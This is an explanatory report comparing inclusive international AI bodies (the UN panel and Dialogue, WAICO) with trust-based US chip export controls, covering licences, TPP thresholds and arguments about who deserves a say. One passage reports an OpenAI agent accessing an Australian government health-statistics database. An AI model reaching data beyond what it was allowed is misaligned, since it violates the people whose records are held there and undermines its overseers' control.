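# Who sets the rules for frontier AI: inclusive international bodies or access to computing power by trust

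## Chips, export licences and the two proposals

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these systems, while people in almost every country use them or are affected by them. There are two broad approaches to governing them across borders. One gives every state a seat in a body that sets common rules. The other lets the states that control advanced chips decide who may have them, based on how much they trust each country or company. Chips matter to both approaches because companies need computing power, or compute, to train and run frontier AI, and most of it comes from data centres full of specialised chips.

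### Why AI needs so many chips

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets them by having the model predict the next piece of a text, measuring the error, adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeating this across an enormous body of writing. Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the parameters to answer a request without changing them.

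Training a model and running it both consist mainly of multiplication and addition. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text, and running takes about two per parameter for every token the model handles. Training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take 6 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁶. An H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak. At that rate, one chip would need more than 3,800 years. A hundred thousand of them working at 40% of their peak would finish in about five weeks.

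Answering one request takes far less computing than training the model, but the model has to run again for every request. A 1,000-token answer from the same invented model takes an H100 about two seconds at peak speed. Half a billion such answers a day would occupy some 11,700 chips around the clock, and real data centres would need more because their chips run well below peak. So a country that trains nothing still has an interest in chips. Its companies can use an open-weight model, one whose learned parameters anyone can download and run, but they need to own or rent chips to serve millions of people with it.

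Few firms can supply the chips that frontier AI needs. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the leading chips, TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan, the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits, and the fast memory comes mainly from South Korea and the United States. China has its own designs, such as Huawei's Ascend chips. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity, and checks where 47 countries and territories appear in it. American and Chinese firms appear in most or all layers. Many countries in South America, Africa, Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Eastern Europe appear in only one or two.

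A place in the chain does not always bring power over it. Vietnamese firms supply one element and four are located in Vietnam, but Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link proves government control. Washington had power over the chain because American technology was at its chokepoints. Before 2025, US officials had already identified chips and chip-making equipment as the chokepoints where they could exert most control, according to the United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

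### From a control list to a licence

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a given destination, buyer or use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces export controls, and its basic guide (BIS, 2020) explains how exporters work out whether they need a licence. They first check whether the item's technical features match an entry on a control list, then use a chart to see whether that entry needs a licence for the destination country. Next they check the end user, because the government lists companies and individuals who may receive nothing, or nothing without a licence, even where the item and the country raise no problem. Finally, they check the end use, because some uses need a licence or are banned outright.

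The control list has an entry for advanced AI chips above a set level of performance. Exporters need a licence to send these chips to China and the other countries under a US arms embargo, and to most countries in two further groups that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists over security and missile concerns. In November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because BIS considered the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Diversion means passing controlled chips, or the use of them, to a party that isn't allowed to have them. Chips bound for American companies in those five countries need no licence if the exporter files reports.

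An exporter may also need a licence because of who owns the buyer. If a Chinese company opens a data centre in a country with no licence requirement of its own, the exporter still needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed this in May 2026. The November 2026 rule extended the end-use step to remote access, the use of chips over a network, usually by renting them from a data centre in another country. An exporter must now apply for a licence if it knows that a data centre will give companies from China or another embargoed country remote access to a large amount of compute.

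Chips that require a licence can still be exported. A shipment may qualify for an exception, a standing permission that BIS writes into the rules for a class of cases. In October 2023, BIS created an exception for chips just below the restricted level, on condition that the government is notified, according to a summary by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A validated end user has a broader permission. BIS approves the company in advance, and the company can then receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment if it meets security conditions.

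Where no exception applies, officials judge the application under a published policy, whose wording often determines the outcome. They may presume approval, presume denial, or weigh each case. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for China but moved Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States, and an American laboratory must test the chips first. The same chips shipped to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial.

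### Chips made outside the United States

Many of these chips never enter the United States. A chip can be made in Taiwan, packaged in Malaysia and installed in Thailand. American rules still apply, on grounds set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

One ground is content. In general a foreign product falls under the US rules when controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% for a short list of countries under the strictest controls. The more important ground for AI is the way the chip came into being, and lawyers call the relevant provision the foreign direct product rule. It applies to a foreign-made chip that meets two conditions:

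- The chip is the direct product of listed US technology or software, or it comes from a plant of which a major component is itself the product of such technology.
- The chip, or the computer that contains it, matches one of the control list's entries for advanced computing.

For advanced computing, the rule then applies to any destination in the world. Because leading chip plants rely on American design software and equipment, the rule covers nearly all the chips that frontier developers outside China want to buy. In November 2026, BIS kept this worldwide scope while repealing other parts of the previous administration's system (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

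A chip can fall under US export rules without needing a US licence. The rules cover an H100 sold from Taiwan to either Japan or Thailand, but ordinarily only the sale to Thailand needs a licence. Foreign firms comply because of the penalties. BIS can put a foreign company on its Entity List, which restricts what others may sell to it, and a chip plant that lost its American tools and software would struggle to keep working.

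### Measuring a chip

The control list needs a number to separate restricted chips from ordinary ones. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, that the chip can perform in theory. Each step counts as two operations, hence the 2. Manufacturers' data sheets normally count that way already, so in practice one takes the advertised trillions of operations per second and multiplies by the bit length, the size of the numbers involved. For the H100 at 16 bits:

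TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800

The formula includes bit length because chips calculate faster with numbers that use fewer bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its highest score counts. BIS disregards the larger figure that sellers often advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

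A total processing performance (TPP) score of 4,800 puts a data-centre chip in the most restricted class, and the H100 scores more than three times that. Buyers could try to get round a limit on TPP alone by linking many smaller chips, so the 2023 rule also tests performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's most advanced silicon. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls in the same class if its density reaches 5.92.

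Later rules also use TPP. BIS set the 2026 threshold for remote access at 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s, in one data centre or a linked group of them. The case-by-case policy for China has a limit of 21,000 TPP per chip. TPP measures only arithmetic performance. The H200 matches the H100 in arithmetic but outperforms it because its memory is larger and faster, which may be why BIS also limited memory speed in the same rule.

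### The two proposals

Supporters of the first proposal want an inclusive multilateral body that any state may join and whose members have equal formal standing. The United Nations process on AI follows this idea, as does the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which its members founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's initiative. They argue that frontier AI affects people everywhere, through their jobs, their security and the information they receive, so their governments should help write the rules. States keep rules more readily when they helped make them. A body open to all can also gather evidence from places that a small group would overlook, and it can work on the AI divide, the gap between countries in their ability to use, build and influence AI. Supporters can accept that AI is dangerous and argue that an accident or a misused model in a country outside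 a small group would harm the group's members as well.

Supporters of the second proposal start from the harm advanced AI could do in hostile hands. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), justified the first controls by citing China's military modernisation, and in 2026 BIS cited weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Chips are physical, scarce and made in few places, so a government can withhold them far more easily than an idea or a published model. Supporters do not see the policy as mainly one of refusal. They would give generous access to a country or company that guards its data centres and knows its customers, but not to one that lets chips leak. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the aim of the 2025 tier system as "ensuring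 that entities and destinations willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations" get the best models and the chips to train them. In July 2026, BIS gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies access to advanced chips without licences (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The first proposal is about who writes the rules and the second is about who gets the chips, so a government could consistently support both or reject both.

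Chip export controls and international rules affect each other. An exporter's conditions become rules for people who had no vote on them. When BIS added the five countries in November 2026, its rule took effect on the day of publication. Anyone may send comments for 60 days, but the US government makes the decision, and BIS named import restrictions among the possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. In turn, if most states agreed on what makes a data centre secure, exporters would have a shared standard for judging trust, and a buyer who was refused could appeal to it. A world body with no control over chips would depend on the goodwill of the states that have them to enforce any limit on training.

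### Chronology

- 7 October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips, of computers that contain them and of chip-making equipment.
- 17 November 2023: BIS brings wider controls into force, with simpler performance tests and more countries.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security adds controls on high-bandwidth memory and further chip-making equipment.
- 15 January 2025: The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts countries into three tiers.
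- 13 May 2025: The Trump administration announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies would have had to comply.
- December 2025: The United States and partner governments begin Pax Silica, a group that cooperates on supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals.
- 15 January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for sales of H200-class chips to China.
- 10 July 2026: BIS grants the United Arab Emirates' government and approved companies licence-free access to advanced chips.
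- July 2026: WAICO's founding members establish the organisation in Shanghai.
- 19 November 2026: BIS extends controls to remote access, adds five countries to the licence requirement and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

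## Bodies open to every state: the United Nations process and WAICO

An international body can be inclusive in one respect and not in another, so it helps to ask four separate questions:

- Who may join? The UN has 193 members and admits almost every recognised state. The G7 has seven, and the host of its summit chooses any guests. In 2026 France brought in India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.
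- Who sets the agenda? A state with a full vote has little influence if others choose the questions.
- How do members decide? In the UN General Assembly each state has one vote. In the International Monetary Fund votes depend mainly on a country's weight in the world economy, and the United States alone holds enough to block the most important decisions.
- What do the decisions bind anyone to do? The UN Security Council can order sanctions that every member must apply. The General Assembly can recommend a policy to states but generally can't impose one.

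Equal votes and binding outcomes tend to be hard to combine. Powerful states accept an equal vote more readily when the outcome doesn't bind them. When it does, they want a veto or a larger share of the votes, as the five permanent members of the Security Council did in 1945.

### How the UN process began

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed 39 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to advise on the international governance of AI. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), examined seven agreements and initiatives from outside the UN, such as the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only the G7 countries had joined all seven. Another 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had joined none.

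The experts recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. They also wanted the UN to coordinate technical standards, train people in poorer countries, start a fund to give those countries access to computing power, agree on a framework for training data and open a small AI office. They considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce, but decided not to propose one yet.

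Days later, in September 2024, the UN's members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding set of commitments on digital cooperation. They promised to create the panel and the dialogue. They committed to less on funding, asking the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to pay for training and infrastructure.

Diplomats needed almost another year to settle the terms, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in August 2025 as resolution 79/325. The resolution's sixth clause scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in 2026, alongside an existing AI summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

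The resolution confines both new bodies to non-military uses of AI. That keeps much of the argument over chips off the UN's agenda, because the United States justified its first chip controls in 2022 by citing China's military modernisation. Governments can raise access to chips in the UN process as a development issue, but they cannot use it to settle whether a military threat justifies withholding them.

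### A panel that assesses but does not recommend

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates and proposes a list of 40, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer. The list must balance regions and sexes, UN staff may not serve, and members must disclose conflicts of interest. According to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), more than 2,600 people were candidates in the first selection, which included an independent review. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

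The Assembly approved the panel's first 40 members in February 2026 over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote was 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States. American diplomats called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Because every country had an equal vote, the United States lost despite having the most power over the supply of chips, which would not happen in a body that weighted votes by computing power. But the Assembly had only appointed scientists, and the United States remained free to ignore them.

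Each year the panel must produce a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel can assess how fast AI is improving, who has access to it and how well a safeguard works, but it can't advise governments to license data centres or lift an export control. Its preliminary report, which came out a week before the Geneva meeting, described trends and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with capabilities, but did not recommend policies.

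The panel informs policy without prescribing it, an approach the UN took from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Scientists can establish how likely a harm is, but a choice between, say, faster development and tighter security also depends on values, and scientists have no special authority over those. The ban on recommendations also makes the panel easier for rival governments to accept, because China and the United States could use the same estimate of a risk and still draw opposite conclusions about chips.

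The drawback is that a government can welcome the report and change nothing. Assessment is also hard to keep separate from advice. If the panel found that only one safeguard worked against a serious danger, readers would take that as a recommendation however carefully the members worded it. The choice of subjects can also favour one policy over another. For example, a chapter on unequal access to computing power helps those who want fewer restrictions on access to chips, while a chapter on AI-assisted cyberattacks helps those who want more.

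So it matters a great deal who the members are. ITU describes them as serving in a personal capacity, independent of governments, companies and institutions. They can still have employers, with a limit of two members per employer. The rules exclude UN staff, but a researcher at an AI company or a state laboratory can serve after disclosing the connection. There is a reasonable case for this, since many of the people who know frontier AI best work for the companies that build it, but disclosure only lets readers know about a conflict of interest and doesn't remove it.

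The selection process is open to criticism because one official, Secretary-General Guterres, draws up the list, and he has campaigned for a larger UN role in AI. The Assembly's vote is a check on that power, but a weak one if states vote on the list as a whole. The nationality cap is a stronger check, because no country can have more than one member in twenty. The first panel has two American and two Chinese members.

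### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half of the arrangement. Its purpose under the resolution is "to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned", as quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

More than 3,000 people attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and representatives of more than 1,000 organisations from industry, civil society, universities and elsewhere. These figures come from the official Co-Chairs' Summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over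 4,200 participants. Even the lower country count equals more than four-fifths of the UN's membership.

Every government had an equal seat, but those with larger delegations could attend more of the sessions. According to the programme in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the session on AI's social and economic effects ran at the same time as the session on the AI divide on the first afternoon, so a country that sent one diplomat had to choose between them.

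The Assembly wrote the agenda's broad themes into the resolution. Two ambassadors to the UN, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, then ran the preparations as co-chairs. They invited governments and others to help chair the sessions (Digital Watch, *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*). From January they held consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning the training, equipment and institutions a country needs to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first.

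That difference reflects who has a vote in the UN. Most member states are developing countries, and few of them have a frontier AI company to regulate, so they use their equal say to ask for the means to take part. A meeting of the few states that make advanced chips would probably start from security instead. Neither agenda is neutral, and a supporter of restricting chips by trust could fairly object that a body of 193 states would have to divide its time between the dangers that worry the chip-making states and everything else.

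Tammsaar had hoped that Geneva would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that produced the UN Charter. The meeting produced something much more modest. The Dialogue adopts no rules, and its main output is a summary for which the two co-chairs are responsible. They identified four areas of "emerging convergence", according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's technology office:

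- AI could do a great deal for development, provided that governments weigh its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, connectivity, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, at every stage of an AI system's life.
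- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together because every state belongs to it.

The second point comes closest to addressing who gets chips. It describes investment and "access to relevant technologies and resources" as essential but doesn't oblige any state to provide them, so a government can refuse an export licence without breaking a commitment. "Emerging convergence" is also weaker than agreement. It records what two ambassadors heard, so a government that dislikes a passage can treat that passage as the ambassadors' opinion.

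A meeting without binding results can still affect what states do. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes an event straight after the Dialogue, where civil-society groups, academics and companies discussed the Dialogue's value with its co-chairs. The moderator argued that shared norms, technical standards and meetings like the Dialogue can give direction while regulation follows. International law has often developed this way. The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of principle, and states turned much of it into binding treaties 18 years later, though frontier AI changes much faster than that.

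The arrangements are also provisional. The panel's first members serve until February 2029. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly will review the whole Global Digital Compact in the session that begins that September. The co-chairs are meant to consult governments beforehand on shared priorities for AI governance. The review is the obvious opportunity to turn the UN process into something firmer.

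### WAICO's treaty and its members

China proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. In June 2026 Chinese officials were preparing to set it up and said all parties were welcome to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July, ten days after the UN Dialogue opened, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

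The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, but it isn't part of the UN and has no mandate from the General Assembly. Guterres attended the ceremony as a guest. WAICO's stated aims are to promote international cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI's development "beneficial, safe and fair". Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) also lists technology exchanges and joint research.

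WAICO's working functions are more concrete. They include harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together and supporting open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) by the RCC, an association of communications authorities in post-Soviet states. Standards could give WAICO real influence even without any power to command. If members wrote a shared standard into their rules for government purchases, companies would have to meet it to win contracts. Chinese companies would benefit if the standard resembled what they already make.

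Another eight countries had signed by the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The regional figures for the first 29 come from The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which cites Reuters, and from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The figures add up to 29 if the 12 Asian countries reported don't include China.

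| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30–31 July 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 10 | 3 (Sudan, Tanzania, Togo) | 13 |
| Asia | 13, including China | 3 (Brunei, Iran, Vietnam) | 16 |
| Europe and the Caucasus | 3 (Belarus, Russia, Serbia) | 1 (Georgia) | 4 |
| Americas | 3 (Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela) | 1 (Dominica) | 4 |
| All | 29 | 8 | 37 |

The Asian founders include Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and four Central Asian states. In November, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun put the number of founding members at 38, one more than the total from the two rounds of signatures, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

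A state that signs a treaty of this kind usually expresses an intention to join, and it takes on the obligations when it ratifies or accepts the text. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and Guo said China was the first to do so. Russia's government accepted it on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify the Chinese government, according to Kazakov's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026). Guo said preparations to get the organisation running were still under way, with a focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for developing countries.

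How equal WAICO's members are in practice will depend on its voting and funding rules. The Chinese ministry's announcement covers the aims, the legal status and the headquarters, but not the voting rule, the budget or the number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. If each member had one vote and many of them paid for the budget, the others could outvote China. If votes were weighted by contributions, or if China paid for most of the staff and programmes, the other members would have much less influence than their seats suggest.

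### Universal or selective

WAICO doesn't fit neatly into either category. A selective grouping picks its members, whereas China has invited every country to join, but those that accepted are not a cross-section of the world. The 29 original signatories did not include the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom or any EU member, and four-fifths of the UN's members had not signed by November. Those governments apparently stayed out by choice, so their absence doesn't show that WAICO is closed, but without them it can't yet claim to represent the world. It also lacks most of the countries whose companies design advanced chips or make the machines for producing them.

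Some state has to propose a new organisation, and some state has to host it, so China's role as founder and host of WAICO is a weaker objection than it may seem. Any host has power over an organisation on its territory. In 2025 the United States refused visas to Palestinian leaders who were due to attend the General Assembly at UN headquarters in New York. WAICO differs from the UN process because its host also started it, led the preparations and receives the other members' notices of acceptance. In the UN process, the General Assembly created the bodies, and a Salvadoran and an Estonian ran the first meeting.

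The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an older Chinese initiative, shows that a body started by China can attract a broad membership. The bank opened in Beijing in 2016 and lends for roads, power plants and similar projects. Its founders included Britain, France and Germany, although the United States and Japan stayed out, and it now has more than 100 members. But China holds over a quarter of the votes, and the most important decisions need three-quarters of them, so China has a veto over those decisions. The bank is much more inclusive in who may join than in how members decide. WAICO could develop the same way, or it could adopt equal votes and stay small.

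### China's own controls

On the day China proposed WAICO, it also released an action plan that describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind" (Xinhua, *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Some Chinese companies act as though they believe this. At about the time of the signing ceremony, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). A developer in Tanzania can use a model like this without a government's permission, and no leading American company offers its best models on those terms.

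The offer still depends on hardware. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of that size needs 5,600 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the developer would need 70 of them just to hold the model, or 18 after compressing it to 4 bits per parameter. China can give away the model, but most of the best chips for running it are subject to American rules.

China also restricts exports. In 2020 it added several AI techniques, including text analysis and personalised recommendation, to its list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. Since 2023 it has also required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced that foreign companies would need its permission to ship certain goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. It would decide case by case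 on goods intended for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. The measure resembled the American rules on foreign-made chips, which Chinese officials had long condemned for interfering in other countries' trade. In November 2025 the ministry suspended it for a year under a truce with Washington.

At home, China controls its most capable models more directly than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The service must also uphold "core socialist values". The rules don't apply to services offered only abroad.

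WAICO can still be a genuine cooperative body even though China restricts exports for its own security. Many such bodies include states that do this, as the United States does. But China has not offered to put its export licences under common rules. On the terms it has announced so far, a WAICO member that wanted Chinese rare earths for a chip plant would apply to the same ministry in Beijing as a non-member.

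## The argument that every affected state should help write the rules

UN Secretary-General Guterres and Chinese diplomats both want every country to have a seat at the table when governments discuss AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from a Washington think tank. The reasoning behind that position has four premises:

1. Frontier AI affects people in every country.
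2. People deserve a say in the rules for things that affect them.
3. A body of all states is a workable way to give them that say.
4. Such a body can decide well enough, and soon enough, for its decisions to matter.

If all four are true, every state should help write the rules for frontier AI. But someone could agree that people everywhere deserve a say and still think a body of 193 states is a poor way to give them one.

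A further, practical argument for including every affected state is that states obey rules more readily when they helped write them. It does not depend on what anyone deserves, so it could be right even if one of the four premises is wrong.

### Being affected and having a say

In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australian voters have no say in how the United States regulates OpenAI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, mentions the case and notes that 128 of the 194 statements in that month's General Assembly debate mentioned AI. Four years earlier, only five delegations had raised it.

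Those speeches are better evidence of what governments worry about than of how AI affects their people, and the effects are certainly uneven. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose a job to a model trained in California, while a herder in Niger might not notice the same model for years. Still, few people on either side of the debate would dispute the premise, which requires only that AI affect every country in some way. An AI-assisted cyberattack or an engineered disease could reach Niger too.

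They are much more likely to dispute that being affected by a decision entitles anyone to a say in it, a claim political theorists call the all-affected principle. A maxim of Roman law held that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval, although the original case concerned the joint guardians of a child. The American political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in *After the Revolution?* (1970), arguing that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to take part in that government. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies the idea to AI. On this view, it matters for democracy whether the affected public had a say in the principles that guide AI governance, through open consultation or representatives.

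The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave a well-known counterexample to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Four men propose to the same woman, and her choice will change all their lives, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. An American official could similarly argue that other countries don't get a vote on who receives chips just because they care a great deal about it.

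Supporters can answer by limiting the principle to decisions that affect people's rights. The rejected suitors lose nothing they had a right to, whereas people have a right to keep strangers' software out of their health records. The narrower principle supports a say in rules on safety and misuse. It gives much less support to a claim on someone else's chips, which needs a separate argument about fairness.

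Another difficulty is working out who is affected. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, pointed out in a 2007 article that this depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote and on what. He concluded that the consistent course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which on most questions means nearly the whole world. That conclusion seems less absurd for frontier AI than for a village speed limit.

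But every affected state can have a say without having an equal one. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. Applied to states, that principle doesn't lead to one vote each. The United States could claim a very large stake, since its companies build much of frontier AI and its adversaries might use the technology against Americans. A poor country with no defences against cyberattack could also claim a very large stake.

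Affected states could also have a say without having a vote. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes that countries with leading developers take responsibility for assessing and governing frontier models, while affected parties keep rights to supervise them. A right to inspect, object or be warned of an accident is easier to defend for 193 states than an equal vote on everything.

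Some theorists, such as Nancy Fraser, prefer a test that depends less on AI's effects and more on who is subject to the rules. This test poses a problem for the rival proposal to grant access to computing power by trust. A Malaysian data-centre company must follow American conditions on its chips, although Malaysians cannot vote in American elections. An American official might reply that the company chose to buy the chips, but the strength of that reply depends on whether it could have bought comparable chips elsewhere.

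### Governments that nobody elected

An international body gives seats to governments, and many governments don't answer to their people. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024 and found that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies. Belarus and Cuba are among WAICO's founders. A Belarusian who fears AI surveillance gains little from a vote cast by the government that might do the surveillance. CSIS raises a similar concern about the UN process, where many governments have insisted on state sovereignty and their right to shape the scientific panel.

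Democracies have a version of this problem too, because giving each state one vote treats people very unequally. Tuvalu has about 10,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, yet each has one vote in the UN General Assembly. A majority of the UN's members could represent well under a tenth of humanity.

The usual defence of including unelected governments is that leaving them out doesn't give their people a say. If Belarus had no seat, Belarusians would live under rules written by politicians who answer to voters in other countries. An unelected government may also share some interests with its people. Vietnam's rulers and hospital patients, for example, both want to stop criminals from shutting down the country's hospitals. This defence works well when the danger comes from outside, but it fails on surveillance and censorship because the government is often the danger.

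Other routes can supplement representation by governments. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written suggestions before the Geneva meeting came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. They point out that power is unequal within countries as well as between them, and want formal ways for evidence from affected communities to shape the Dialogue's priorities and findings. This would help, but nobody elected the civil society groups either, and a group with enough staff and good enough English to write a submission may know little about the people it describes.

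*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) is more sceptical of global institutions in general. It argues that people accept rules as legitimate when they see them as made by their own political community, through institutions they already recognise. On this view, no single global design can produce that acceptance everywhere, although the same principles can be used in different countries. If this is right, a world body should agree on principles and leave parliaments and courts to turn them into rules. An autocracy would lack that last step, so the rules could be legitimate in Brazil but much less so in Belarus, even if both governments had signed the same text.

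Some governments are unelected, which weakens the case for giving every affected state an equal vote more than the case for hearing from each of them. An official from an autocracy can still truthfully report that a model has caused damage there, and other states would need to know.

### Smaller groups of capable states

Governments that want results quickly often start with a few partners. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why this tends to work. In a small group, each member gains enough from a shared benefit to help provide it, and the others notice when one shirks. The G7 began talks on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in May 2023 and published it five months later.

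For frontier AI, the smallest useful group may be two states. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, 2026). Before the November talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The UN Dialogue could not have reached that agreement because the General Assembly limited the Dialogue to non-military uses.

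So far the two governments have made promises but no rules. According to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, the September summit ended without a binding agreement on AI, and Trump intended to leave regulation of advanced systems "exactly where it is". A channel for warnings is still useful in an emergency, and two governments can set one up without asking the other 191 governments.

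The main difficulty for any small group is the states outside it. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for wider involvement may be effectiveness, since bad actors can move to another country or hide their location. If the G7 banned a dangerous kind of model, a developer could move to a state that never agreed to the ban. That state might welcome the jobs, and it could object, with some justice, that nobody had consulted it.

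How easily a developer could do this depends on the activity. Training a very large model takes so many advanced chips that few countries could host it without suppliers noticing, so a group that includes the chip-making states could probably stop most of it. But someone who already has a model's parameters needs far fewer chips to run it, and a small group has much less control over that. Such a group is therefore probably enough for rules about building frontier models, but not for rules about using them.

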